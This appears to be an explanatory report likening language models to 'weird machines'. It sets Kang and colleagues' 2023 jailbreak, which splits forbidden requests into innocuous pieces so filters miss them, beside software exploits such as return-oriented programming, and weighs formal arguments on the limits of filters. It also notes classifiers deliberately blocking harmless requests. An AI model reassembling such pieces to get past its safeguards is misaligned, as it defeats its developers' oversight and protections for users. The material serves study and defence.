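# Language models as weird machines and what that means for behavioural constraints

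## Safety training and prompts that act as programs

In computer security, a weird machine is an unintended computer that an attacker programs by sending crafted inputs to a system built for some other purpose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be compared to weird machines because they follow instructions in ordinary text, and a piece of text can amount to a small program. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, but researchers disagree about whether the refusals can hold against someone who builds a forbidden request out of steps that are each allowed.

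### How a model comes to follow instructions

During pre-training, developers run a language model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given a question, it may well produce several more questions, because lists of questions are common in the writing it learned from.

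Two further stages turn the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually follows. People rank several answers to the same request, and the developers fit a second model to predict those rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the method's main limitations that the people doing the ranking are a fairly narrow group. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT first demonstrated that RLHF could turn GPT-3, a base model, into one that follows users' directions.

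This process gives the model a general ability to follow written instructions, which extends well beyond the examples in the training data. Unlike a calculator's maker, who chooses its buttons, the developers don't list the commands the model will accept. This generality makes the model useful, but it also leads the model to follow odd, program-like requests that its developers never anticipated.

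### What safety training and filters add

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect certain requests. It uses much the same tools as before, namely examples of good refusals and scores that favour declining a dangerous request over fulfilling it. This training need not remove the model's ability to fulfil those requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and which Anthropic uses in some tests of what the model can do.

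Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, so developers measure refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from the company's own cybersecurity tests, in which people or programs try to persuade the model to comply. Its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

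Partly for this reason, developers also put filters around the model. A filter is a separate program or model that checks requests before the model answers them, answers before the user receives them, or both, and blocks some of them. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort content into allowed and blocked. To revise its biology classifier, Anthropic changed the written rules on what to block and allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier on it. The revised version triggers on far fewer harmless biology requests than the one first launched.

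Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users therefore see the model turn down reasonable work. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which describes a model from November 2026, a less capable model answers many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity instead.

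In this report, a behavioural constraint is any rule about what a model may output or do, whether developers train it into the model or a filter enforces it. Since a filter sits outside the model, a company can change it without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's system card states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

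### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, and to succeed it must also get past any filters. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives a similar definition, which covers any attempt by a system's direct user to circumvent restrictions on its outputs. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's restrictions, whereas in prompt injection an attacker exploits the way an application joins untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, to its own trusted instructions, so that the model obeys the untrusted text.

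Some jailbreaks are narrow and elicit one particular behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across most forbidden requests of a given kind. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, but hopes its own testers will find any universal ones before attackers do.

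Even a narrow jailbreak can lead to a model's suspension. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic suspended the model for all users, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. Anthropic rates the jailbreak as minor. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but it based the rating on a sensible check, in which several weaker models completed the same tasks.

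### Four abilities and what they add up to

In February 2023, Kang, Li and colleagues gave an early and clear account of how a prompt can work like a program, and why this is a problem for safeguards. In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, they argued that the better a language model follows instructions, the more it resembles an ordinary computer program, and the more open it is to attacks that security researchers already know from such programs. They identified four abilities, which they called "gadgets", a term from return-oriented programming, an attack that chains together fragments of code already in a computer's memory.

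Three of the four appear in a single harmless prompt. It gives the name b to the words "Write a Twitter thread" and the name a to the words "on inflation". This is variable assignment, in which a short label stands for a piece of text. The prompt then tells the model to write down "b + a", which is string concatenation, the joining of two pieces of text end to end. Finally, it tells the model to answer the resulting prompt. Carrying out one instruction and then another that depends on it is sequential composition. ChatGPT wrote out the joined sentence, which the user had never typed in one piece, and then produced the thread.

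The remaining ability is branching, or doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Kang and colleagues set c to "the price of eggs" and d to "Write a reddit post about". If c contains the word "eggs", the model should join c and d and answer the result. Otherwise, it should go back to the pieces about inflation.

In this example, joining c and d in the order the prompt specifies puts the topic before the instruction, so the result isn't a proper request. An interpreter for a real programming language would simply produce the garbled string. Kang and colleagues leave out the model's output, but they present the example as one that works, so presumably the model responded to the intended request anyway. If so, a language model can repair mistakes in the "program", which helps honest users and attackers alike, but it also can't be relied on to execute the steps exactly as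 written.

A thread on inflation is harmless however someone asks for it, but a person can split a forbidden request into pieces in the same way. An input filter that looks for forbidden requests then receives only the pieces, and none of them has to look forbidden.

### The 2023 experiment

To test this in practice, Kang and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios, five in each of five categories of misuse, and tried them on OpenAI's models. An attempt succeeded only if it triggered none of OpenAI's three defences at the time: the input filter, the output filter, and the model's training to give useless answers to malicious requests. They tried each scenario first as a plain request and then with each of their attacks, including one that split the request into parts for the model to reassemble. They report their results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of scenarios.

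| Category | Plain requests that passed | Split requests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fake product endorsements | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Kang and colleagues report a 92% success rate for splitting, counting only the twelve scenarios that the defences had stopped at first. Thirteen other plain requests had already gone through. Splitting worked in eleven of the twelve scenarios and failed in one, which involved phishing. None of the plain requests for scams or fake endorsements triggered a defence, and Kang and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI did not class them as malicious.

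The attacks succeeded in eleven of twelve scenarios, a small sample but a result that is hard to attribute to luck. They also took little effort, since the researchers needed fewer than ten attempts to write each prompt. The text the model produced was still usable. In a separate test, human raters scored ChatGPT's scam emails at 4.42 out of 5 for how convincing they were, against 1.66 for the original GPT-3.

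The experiment's implications for composition in particular are less clear. The printed examples of the splitting attack also wrap the request in a fictional frame, and there is no test of splitting alone. The two other attacks did slightly better, succeeding in every scenario. One disguised sensitive words with misspellings or synonyms, and the other built up an invented situation over several prompts. If a misspelling was enough to defeat the filters of early 2023, the success of splitting may mostly show that the filters were poor, and it is only weak evidence that there is something special about programs made of prompts.

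Kang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023, and OpenAI changed its defences so that many of the specific prompts stopped working. Modified versions still got through, as one would expect if OpenAI had blocked particular wordings but not the underlying method. This evidence is anecdotal, because the paper doesn't report how many modifications the researchers tried or how often those worked.

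Newer models have long since replaced the ChatGPT of early 2023, so the success rates don't measure how vulnerable current systems are. OpenAI reports that new methods of safety training have made GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. But current models still have the four abilities. They need to be able to assign a name, join two pieces of text, follow steps in order and act on a condition to be useful for writing software, or for much else.

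### Where a constraint attaches

This raises the question of whether a constraint applies to each operation, to the request that the operations form together, or to the result in the world.

Suppose a developer wanted to forbid threads on inflation. A rule about single operations would not work, because the operations in the example are joining text and following steps, and nobody would want a model that refused to do those. A rule about the whole request is more promising, but the model or a filter would have to work out what the pieces request when combined. That would not have been difficult in the 2023 example, because ChatGPT wrote out the complete request before answering it, so the forbidden sentence appeared in plain text in the output, though not in the prompt. With other compositions, the model might not write out the complete request.

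A rule about the result requires much more. A person could request a paragraph on wages in one conversation and a paragraph on prices in another, then assemble the thread themselves. Neither request would be forbidden, and each answer would be fine by itself. OpenAI has been improving how its safeguards handle context across conversations, which should help in some of these cases, but none of its safeguards can check what a person does with the text afterwards.

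There are three broad answers to the problem. The first is that rules on single behaviours cannot hold, because there are always other ways to produce the same forbidden thing from permitted parts. Another reason, which Kang and colleagues argue by analogy with the theory of computation, is that an input filter cannot in general predict what a complicated prompt will lead to without running the model. The second answer is that jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, where a model can understand an input that the training did not cover (NIST gives this diagnosis for one large class of jailbreaks), and that better training can close those gaps by teaching the model to recognise a forbidden request in any form. The third is that guarantees must come from outside the model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues this for prompt injection in *Prompt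 injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written on the Centre's behalf. He says that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so designers should rely on ordinary, predictable software to limit what the whole system can do.

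## Weird machines and code-reuse attacks in software

The argument that people can always recombine permitted parts into something forbidden comes from software security, where it has decades of attacks behind it.

### Origin of the phrase

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, introduced the phrase "weird machine" in a 2009 talk. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* explains that it at first referred to the most advanced attacks of the time. The following year, in *Hacking & Computer Science*, Bratus summarized the idea as "One intended machine, endless weird machines."

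*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers came to think this way. The classic attack of the 1990s was the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, fails to check the input's length and copies in more than fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address to which the program will jump when it finishes its current task. An attacker who controls the excess can replace that address with one that leads to their own code. Most people who learned this technique focused on the attacker's code. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that the program's own code carries out much of the attack, since its copying routine overwrites the address and its return instruction makes the jump.

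Attackers later found many more operations they could borrow. One came from the memory allocator, the part of a program that tracks which blocks of memory are free. Some allocators store their records between the blocks. If an attacker uses an overflow to alter those records, the allocator will write a value of their choice to an address of their choice during its routine cleanup. Bratus and colleagues call such operations "weird instructions". They regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people had considered impossible.

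Two of these researchers, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, also developed language-theoretic security, which treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language with a grammar. The part of the program that reads input is a recogniser for that language. This gives a mathematical reason for some failures. Web security certificates, for example, depend on the issuing authority and the user's browser interpreting a certificate the same way. A general procedure can check whether two recognisers always agree when the grammars are simple, but no such procedure exists above a certain level of complexity.

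In *Exploitation and state machines* (2011), Thomas Dullien, a security researcher also known as Halvar Flake, credited Bratus with the term "weird machine" and called the underlying ideas folklore, known to everyone who had built a sophisticated exploit but never properly written down. Dullien published definitions in December 2017. They are the most careful account of what a weird machine is, and the rest of the theory here follows them.

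### Software as an emulator

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien begins with the software that the developer meant to write. A real computer has finite memory, so any program on it can in principle be described as a finite-state machine, which is a (usually enormous) set of states with rules that give the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Dullien calls the machine that the developer meant to create the intended finite-state machine. It is rarely written down. The programmer has it more or less completely in mind and writes code to make a general-purpose computer behave like it. The code is therefore a possibly faulty emulator of the intended machine.

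It is hard to define a bug without this description of programming, roundabout as it may seem, because code can only be wrong by comparison with what a correct version would have done.

The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine, since every combination of values in its memory counts as a separate state. Dullien divides them into three sets that don't overlap:

- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. Formally, Dullien defines a partial function from the computer's states to the intended machine's states, and the sane states are those for which the function has a value.
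- A transitory state is a step on the way between two sane states. Adding an entry to a list may take several instructions, and halfway through, the memory matches neither the old list nor the new one. To count as transitory, a state must lead to the intended destination whatever further input arrives, and before the computer outputs anything.
- A weird state is any other state. It has no meaning in terms of the intended machine, and nobody decided what should happen there.

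Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states. Hardware faults can also cause them, as can errors introduced while storing or transmitting a program.

### Input as a form of programming

A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running. Its code still transforms one state into the next, but these transformations make sense only for states of the intended machine.

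Dullien explains what an attacker can do with this by looking at ordinary computing from the attacker's side. Programmers think of the code as the program and the user's input as data. But each input also causes a definite change of state, just as an instruction does, so an attacker who controls only the input can treat it as the program, and the code and memory as the machine that runs it. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The second is only a curiosity while the computer stays in sane states, because inputs can do nothing that the intended machine doesn't allow, but in a weird state they may be able to do much more.

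Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the intended machine's emulated transitions operate on weird states. It starts in the weird state that the attacker reached. If it returns to a sane or transitory state, it halts and the program resumes its normal work.

In this theory, exploitation means choosing a suitable sane state to start from (setup), moving the computer into a weird state (instantiation), and sending inputs that violate a security property (programming). A security property is a statement in the intended machine's specification about its states, inputs and outputs, such as "nobody can read a secret without the password". A crash that violates no such property is a malfunction but not an exploit. The exploit is a program for the weird machine, and any given flaw probably allows infinitely many programs that achieve the same thing.

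Weird machines are awkward to program because nobody designed their instruction sets. The attacker has to work out what each input does, and many inputs crash the program. It is also hard to predict how much a particular weird machine can compute. A more complicated intended machine seems to give the attacker more instructions, but the details of the implementation matter just as much.

### One server, two implementations

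To show how much they matter, Dullien describes a small server that stores secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the password matches a stored pair, the server outputs that pair's secret and deletes the pair, so a user can retrieve a secret by sending its password with any nonzero number. The server holds at most 5,000 pairs and outputs zero if a request is invalid or there is no room for a new pair.

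The security property is that nobody can obtain a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien formalises this as a game in the style of cryptography. The attacker commits to a strategy and exchanges messages with the server for as long as they like. The defender then stores a random password and secret, and the attacker continues. If the attacker sends *n* messages in total, the chance that the server ever outputs the defender's secret should be at most *n*/2³². Guessing gives about the same chance, since there are roughly 4.3 billion possible passwords and each message can try one.

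Dullien wrote the server twice, for a toy computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. The flat-array version stores each password-secret pair in two fixed cells and searches the array from the beginning every time. The linked-list version uses three cells per pair, for the password, the secret and a link, which is the number of the cell where the next entry begins. One chain of links connects the entries in use and another connects the free ones, so the server doesn't have to search through empty cells. As long as nothing corrupts the memory, both versions emulate the same intended machine.

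The attacker can stop the program at any moment, flip one bit of memory and let the program continue. The attacker can't change the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. This is deliberately more power than most real attackers have, because a design that withstands a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones. Bit flips can also be exploited in practice. In 2015 Dullien and Mark Seaborn used Rowhammer, a hardware fault that makes some memory chips flip bits, to gain the highest level of control over a computer.

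One bit flip is enough to defeat the linked list. The attacker first stores and withdraws a few pairs of their own, until one of them lies directly before the defender's pair in memory. They then flip the lowest bit of a link that leads to this entry, which raises the link by one. The server now starts reading the entry one cell too late, so it treats the attacker's secret as the password, the entry's own link as the secret, and the defender's password, which is in the next cell, as the link.

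The attacker then needs only two ordinary requests to complete the attack. First, they send their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match, outputs the supposed secret and marks the supposed entry as free by writing the location of the next free space into the cell it treats as the entry's link. That cell holds the defender's password, which is overwritten with the number 12. The attacker can work out this number from the number of entries in memory, so they send 12 as a password and receive the defender's secret.

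The attacker sends nine messages. Seven are setup, the flip instantiates the weird machine, and the other two are the exploit's program, each a normal request to withdraw a secret. Using all nine messages to guess the secret would succeed about once in 477 million attempts, while this attack works almost every time.

Dullien, however, goes through everything a single bit flip can do to the flat array and finds five possible effects. For each one, an attacker who can't flip bits can get the same result, or at least the same output.

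| Effect of the flip | State afterwards | What an attacker without the flip can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one bit of a password | Sane | Withdraw the pair and store it again under the new password |
| Changes one bit of a secret | Sane | Withdraw the pair and store it again with the new secret |
| Turns a password into zero, which empties the slot | Sane | Withdraw the pair |
| Makes two passwords identical | Weird | Keep one of the pairs under a password that nobody else uses |
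| Turns a secret into zero | Weird | Send an invalid request, for which the server also outputs zero |

These replacements require the attacker to know the password. Flipping a bit of a password they don't know doesn't help, because they don't know the altered password either. The two weird states don't help either, because whatever the attacker sends next, the server either stays in a weird state of the same kind or returns to a sane one.

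Imitating a flip takes extra messages because the server always puts a new pair in the first empty slot. To put one in a particular slot, an attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 others with dummy pairs and clear them afterwards. This takes up to 9,998 messages, and Dullien rounds the total up to 10,000.

Dullien concludes that the flip gives the attacker an advantage of less than one bit, meaning that it less than doubles their chance of success. This doesn't quite follow for short attacks. If an attacker without the flip can match an attack of *n* messages by using *n* + 10,000 messages, the flip is worth at most 10,000 extra guesses. For an attack of nine messages, that many extra guesses would much more than double the chance of success. But the chance would still be only about one in 429,000, so the contrast with the linked list still holds.

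In the flat array, a cell's position determines whether it holds a password or a secret, and nothing the server stores can change this. In the linked list, the links stored in some cells determine how the server interprets others, so changing one bit of a link can change the meaning of whole entries. The flat array is safer but slower, because the server has to go through all 5,000 slots to establish that a password is new. A programmer who cared about speed would probably choose the linked list.

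### Unintended jumps between sane states

Three of the five effects on the flat array take the server from one sane state to another along a path the intended machine does not have. Dullien's proof covers these effects, but they fall outside his definition of a weird machine because they involve no weird state. In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Paykin, Mertens and colleagues consider this a gap. If a program jumped from "logged out" to "logged in" without asking for a password, both states would be sane, but most people would still call the jump an exploit.

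Paykin and colleagues define exploits by behaviour, comparing a program's high-level source with the compiled version that runs. An exploit is an interaction with the compiled version whose result no interaction with the source program could produce, and the weird machine is the set of all such results. In one of their examples, the user supplies a whole number and the source program looks up the matching database record. The compiled version handles the number as text, so a user who adds a condition that is always true receives every record in the table.

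The definition from Paykin and colleagues also has a drawback, because what counts as secure depends on the programming language. They describe a login program with the password written into its source code, and an attack that makes the compiled program print that password. By their definition this is not an exploit, because other code could have included the password as a lucky guess and printed the same text, and the C language does nothing to keep such constants secret. Dullien's definition could count this attack as an exploit if the specification said the password was secret. Under either definition, someone has to decide what the system should do before anyone can say that an attacker has made it do something else.

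### Return-oriented programming

Most of the attacks that Dullien's theory explains predate it. An obvious defence against buffer overflows is to stop the attacker's code from running. By 2007 Windows, Linux and other systems, with support from Intel and AMD processors, could prevent any region of memory from being both writable and executable. An attacker could still write code into memory, but the processor wouldn't run it.

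Attackers turned to code that was already in memory. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer used an overflow to call a function in the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. Others soon learned to call several functions in a row. Defenders seem to have thought this attack was weaker because the attacker could not branch between functions and because the library's maintainers could remove the functions that attackers found most useful.

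Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that both reasons were mistaken. His attack runs fragments of existing code, often only two or three instructions long, without calling any functions. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, which takes the address of the next instruction from the stack, a region of memory that the attacker has overwritten. A list of addresses on the stack therefore works as a program, with each return instruction starting the next fragment. Shacham combined these fragments into gadgets for moving data, doing arithmetic, branching and making requests to the operating system. With enough gadgets, an attacker can carry out any computation.

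Many of the fragments are unintended. Instructions for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, vary in length, and Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces. Someone who starts reading at the wrong letter can find "dress" in "address", or "head" in "the address". Similarly, a processor that starts in the middle of one instruction will often decode a different, valid one. Shacham argued that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough useful fragments for arbitrary computation.

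The technique also works on processors other than x86. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues built a full set of gadgets for SPARC, a processor family whose instructions all have the same length, and other researchers extended the technique to several more families. Roemer and colleagues conclude that a system can be made to perform malicious computation even if it keeps out malicious code.

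On most systems, an attacker needs to reuse only enough existing code to switch off the memory protection that stops injected code from running. Building arbitrary computation entirely from fragments of existing code is useful mainly where that protection is permanent, as it was on the iPhone and on one model of voting machine. Solar Designer and other earlier researchers are credited with the basic idea of code reuse.

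### Control-flow integrity and data-only attacks

Some of the first defences against return-oriented programming relied on its use of return instructions. Researchers soon produced a variant that used none.

Control-flow integrity, a more general defence, works out in advance where each jump in a program may lead, then checks the jumps as the program runs. *Control jujutsu* (2015) explains that it does this by tagging the permitted destinations. Versions that use only a few tags to save time have proved ineffective, because many destinations share each tag. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues examined the strictest fixed policy that still leaves a program working and found that even its protection has limits. The reason, according to the Chaos Computer Club's (2015) summary of a talk on these attacks, is that an attacker can still send the program along valid paths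 that nobody intended.

An attacker can also leave the jumps alone and change only a program's data, such as a marker that records whether a user is an administrator. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, a survey of these data-only attacks, notes that some require flipping only a single bit. In *Data-Oriented Programming*, Hu, Shinde and Adrian (2016) found that eight of nine real programs contained the pieces needed to simulate arbitrary computation, and confirmed that an attacker could combine those pieces in two of them. One of their complete attacks ran a bot that took commands over the network. It worked despite two standard defences, a ban on running injected code and the random placement of code and data in memory.

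Dullien's server is a small example of this. Both versions have perfect control-flow integrity, and the attacker who steals a secret from the linked-list version never diverts a jump. Dullien thinks attackers like to take over a program's jumps because they can then stop programming the weird machine, which is difficult, and program the ordinary processor, which they understand. A defence that prevents this makes attacks less convenient, but how many it makes impossible depends on the program and what it has to protect.

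Code reuse is still a standard attack technique. *Synthesis of Code-Reuse Attacks from p-code Programs* (DenHoed and Melham, 2025) describes return-oriented programming as the prevailing method of exploiting memory corruption. Google's KernelCTF programme pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. Of the 70 exploits it had accepted, 52 used code reuse, according to *ropbot*, a February 2026 conference paper by Zeng, Schloegel and colleagues. The figure shows that the technique works against important, actively maintained software, but not how often criminals use it, because KernelCTF entrants choose their own methods.

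Zeng and colleagues also made the attacks easier to build. Earlier tools selected fragments and then tested whether they worked together. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of fragments. Their tool first groups fragments into blocks that will always work together. For one central task, loading chosen values into the processor's registers, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of fragments. In practice, the tool was a hundred to a thousand times faster.

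Paykin and colleagues, drawing on Bratus and Anna Shubina, point out that attackers care less about whether a weird machine can compute everything in theory than about how easily they can program it. It is easiest to program when small pieces combine predictably.

The 2026 results from Zeng and colleagues depend on the assumption that the target does not use the form of control-flow integrity that protects return addresses, which some newer processors support in hardware. Code reuse therefore probably still succeeds partly because some systems run without the available protection.

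### Mitigations and proofs

In his 2011 slides, Dullien summed up the history of such defences as a short computer program. In it, attackers find a way to program the weird machine, defenders block it, and attackers change it slightly. After some months or years the new method becomes public, and the program loops back to the defenders' step.

In his later paper, Dullien explains why this keeps happening. He writes that defences against one particular way of attacking a flaw are "akin to blacklisting a particular programming language idiom". If a rule bans one kind of loop, programmers will write another kind. Finding a new idiom takes the attacker some effort, but they may have to do it only once, because they can reuse it in later attacks on the same target.

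He allows that banning an idiom can work if the idiom is important and there is no way around it. He thinks defences are better if they work however the attacker programs the weird machine. Such defences detect corrupted memory, or large classes of weird states, and shut the program down quickly. One example is a strong stack cookie, a secret value next to a return address. If an overflow has changed the value, the program stops before it can jump to the wrong place.

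*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, is more pessimistic. It argues that attackers now mostly reuse a system's own mechanisms, which are working as designed, and that no collection of separate countermeasures will be enough without a much better theory of how those mechanisms interact. This judgement rests on experience rather than proof, though the experience covers several decades and many kinds of software and hardware.

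The flat array shows that designers can sometimes escape the loop altogether. Dullien's proof covers every sequence of messages an attacker could send, including ones nobody has thought of. It shows that the bit flip lets an attacker achieve hardly anything they couldn't achieve without it.

The proof is narrow, however. It covers only one flip in a 45-line program, and it assumes that the server is secure when nothing corrupts its memory. Dullien considers it extremely difficult to show that a flaw is harmless in a complex system. Experts have often got this wrong. For example, many thought attackers could not exploit certain flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server.

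A proof also guarantees only the property it covers. Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity partly because it can provably prevent an attacker from hijacking a program's jumps, whereas the ban on running injected code had no such guarantee. Even if that proof is sound, the program's data can still be exposed.

Paykin and colleagues give a very small example of what it takes to get a design exactly right. A program prints a number that can't be negative in the original language. The compiled version lacks this restriction, so an attacker can make it print negative numbers. A check that skips the printing when the number is negative prevents this, but the compiled program can now print nothing at all, which the original could never do. If the check prints zero instead, the compiled program can print only what the original could, and Paykin and colleagues can prove that no weird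 machine remains.

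## The view that rules on single behaviours cannot hold

The in-principle argument against rules on single behaviours is that users can combine a model's abilities in too many ways for a developer ever to finish listing the forbidden ones. The four abilities that Kang and colleagues identified are the primitives, or basic operations, from which a user can build a prompt. If each step of a ten-step prompt uses one of the four, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Twenty steps allow about 1.1 trillion. These figures are too low because they exclude variation in the text that each step works on. An attacker would need only one forbidden sequence that the developer's list had missed.

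This is a good argument against lists, which share the weakness Dullien described in software defences that ban one programming idiom. But a rule doesn't have to be a list. "No odd numbers" excludes infinitely many numbers, and anyone can apply it by looking at the last digit. "No threads on inflation" likewise covers every sequence that ends in such a thread. So the number of sequences matters less than whether some procedure can work out where a given sequence leads.

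In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) makes the count more exact with a theorem about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides from the code alone whether they may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook can contain any finite rule, provided that a machine can check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rulebook of *n* bits never approves a bad program, it also fails to approve some good program of about *n* bits. A slightly longer rulebook that meets the same condition still fails to approve some good program, which may just be slightly longer too.

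Under this theorem, then, rules do fail in some cases, but the failures are harmless. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe never approves a dangerous one, though it rejects some safe ones. Anthropic makes the same trade-off with its "safety margin".

### The appeal to Rice's theorem

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal version of the case against filters. It defines censorship as a function *f* that returns a string *x* unchanged if *x* belongs to the set *P* of permitted strings. Otherwise *f* returns a string from *P*, such as "I am unable to answer". The function can act on the user's input or on the model's output.

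Glukhov and colleagues call a rule syntactic if it defines *P* by the form of a string, for example by excluding every string that contains a word from a given list. Semantic rules define *P* by meaning, for example by excluding every explanation of how to commit tax fraud. The argument is mainly directed at semantic rules.

The first part of the argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. The theorem applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

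In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is true. The conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program would have to settle this question and all others like it.

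Glukhov and colleagues conclude that, because language models read and write programs, no filter can reliably decide whether the programs passing through it are permissible. They concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and handle inputs and outputs of limited length. If a program can run only for a fixed time, a checker can run it for that long and observe what it does. They reply that detecting malware is still hard in practice. That is true, but we know it from experience, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

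They also concede that the result covers only programs. The revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues' *Position* (2024), nevertheless presents it as a limit on judging text in general. That is too broad, because a paragraph on inflation is not a program, and Rice's theorem doesn't make it hard to recognise. Even where a prompt does work like a program, the model's answer has a limited length, so a developer can run the model and check the answer before the user receives it.

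With a time limit, every rule becomes checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker were quick, the program would have time to do this, and the checker would be wrong.

So there is no general shortcut, although the difficult cases seem to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with some that refer to themselves, and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". This is only partly reassuring, since jailbreaks are adversarial too. But an attacker who wanted to use the self-referring program would need a working copy of the checker. A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable set of programs that includes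 everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can either allow or refuse any program that falls in neither group.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues for similar limits by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Like Rice's theorem, it shows that exceptions exist but not how often they come up in practice.

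### Everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that also holds for strings of limited length, so they added a second theorem about invertible re-codings. A re-coding assigns every string a replacement string, and it is invertible if no two strings get the same replacement, so that the recipient can always recover the original.

The theorem assumes that if a string is forbidden, so is any re-coded version that the recipient can decode. It also assumes that the model can apply any re-coding a user describes. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that if the filter cannot find out which re-codings a user can undo, the permitted set must contain either every string or none.

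The proof is easy to follow with only four possible strings, A, B, C and D. Suppose the filter permits A, B and C but forbids D. One user has a re-coding that swaps A and D and leaves B and C unchanged. This user asks for D in re-coded form, the model prints A, and the user decodes it to get D. By the first premise, the filter should have blocked A.

Another user might have a re-coding that swaps B and D, so the filter must also block B and, by the same reasoning, C. The filter must therefore either block all four strings or permit D. The general proof matches a group of forbidden strings with an equally large group of permitted ones, but the argument also works with one of each.

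The result is slightly odd because the filter, by definition, replaces a forbidden string with a permitted one, so a filter that permits nothing cannot print even a refusal. The sensible reading is that the filter must either allow everything or always print the same message, which gives the user no information. Glukhov and colleagues come close to this later in the paper, where they conclude that an output filter can permit only a single string.

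### How much a possible code proves

The theorem depends on treating a string that *could* stand for something forbidden as if it did. In the example, the filter has to block A because some user might be able to turn it into D, even though most people who receive A presumably wanted A itself.

Suppose 1,000 people use the model. 999 ask plainly for A, B or C in equal numbers, and one asks for D, disguised by a re-coding chosen at random. The model prints A for 333 of the plain requests, and the disguised D has a one-in-four chance of also coming out as A. When the model prints A, the chance that it stands for D is therefore about 1 in 1,333. Blocking A on this basis would be absurd. The same reasoning would require a filter to block weather forecasts, since two people can agree to let a forecast mean anything.

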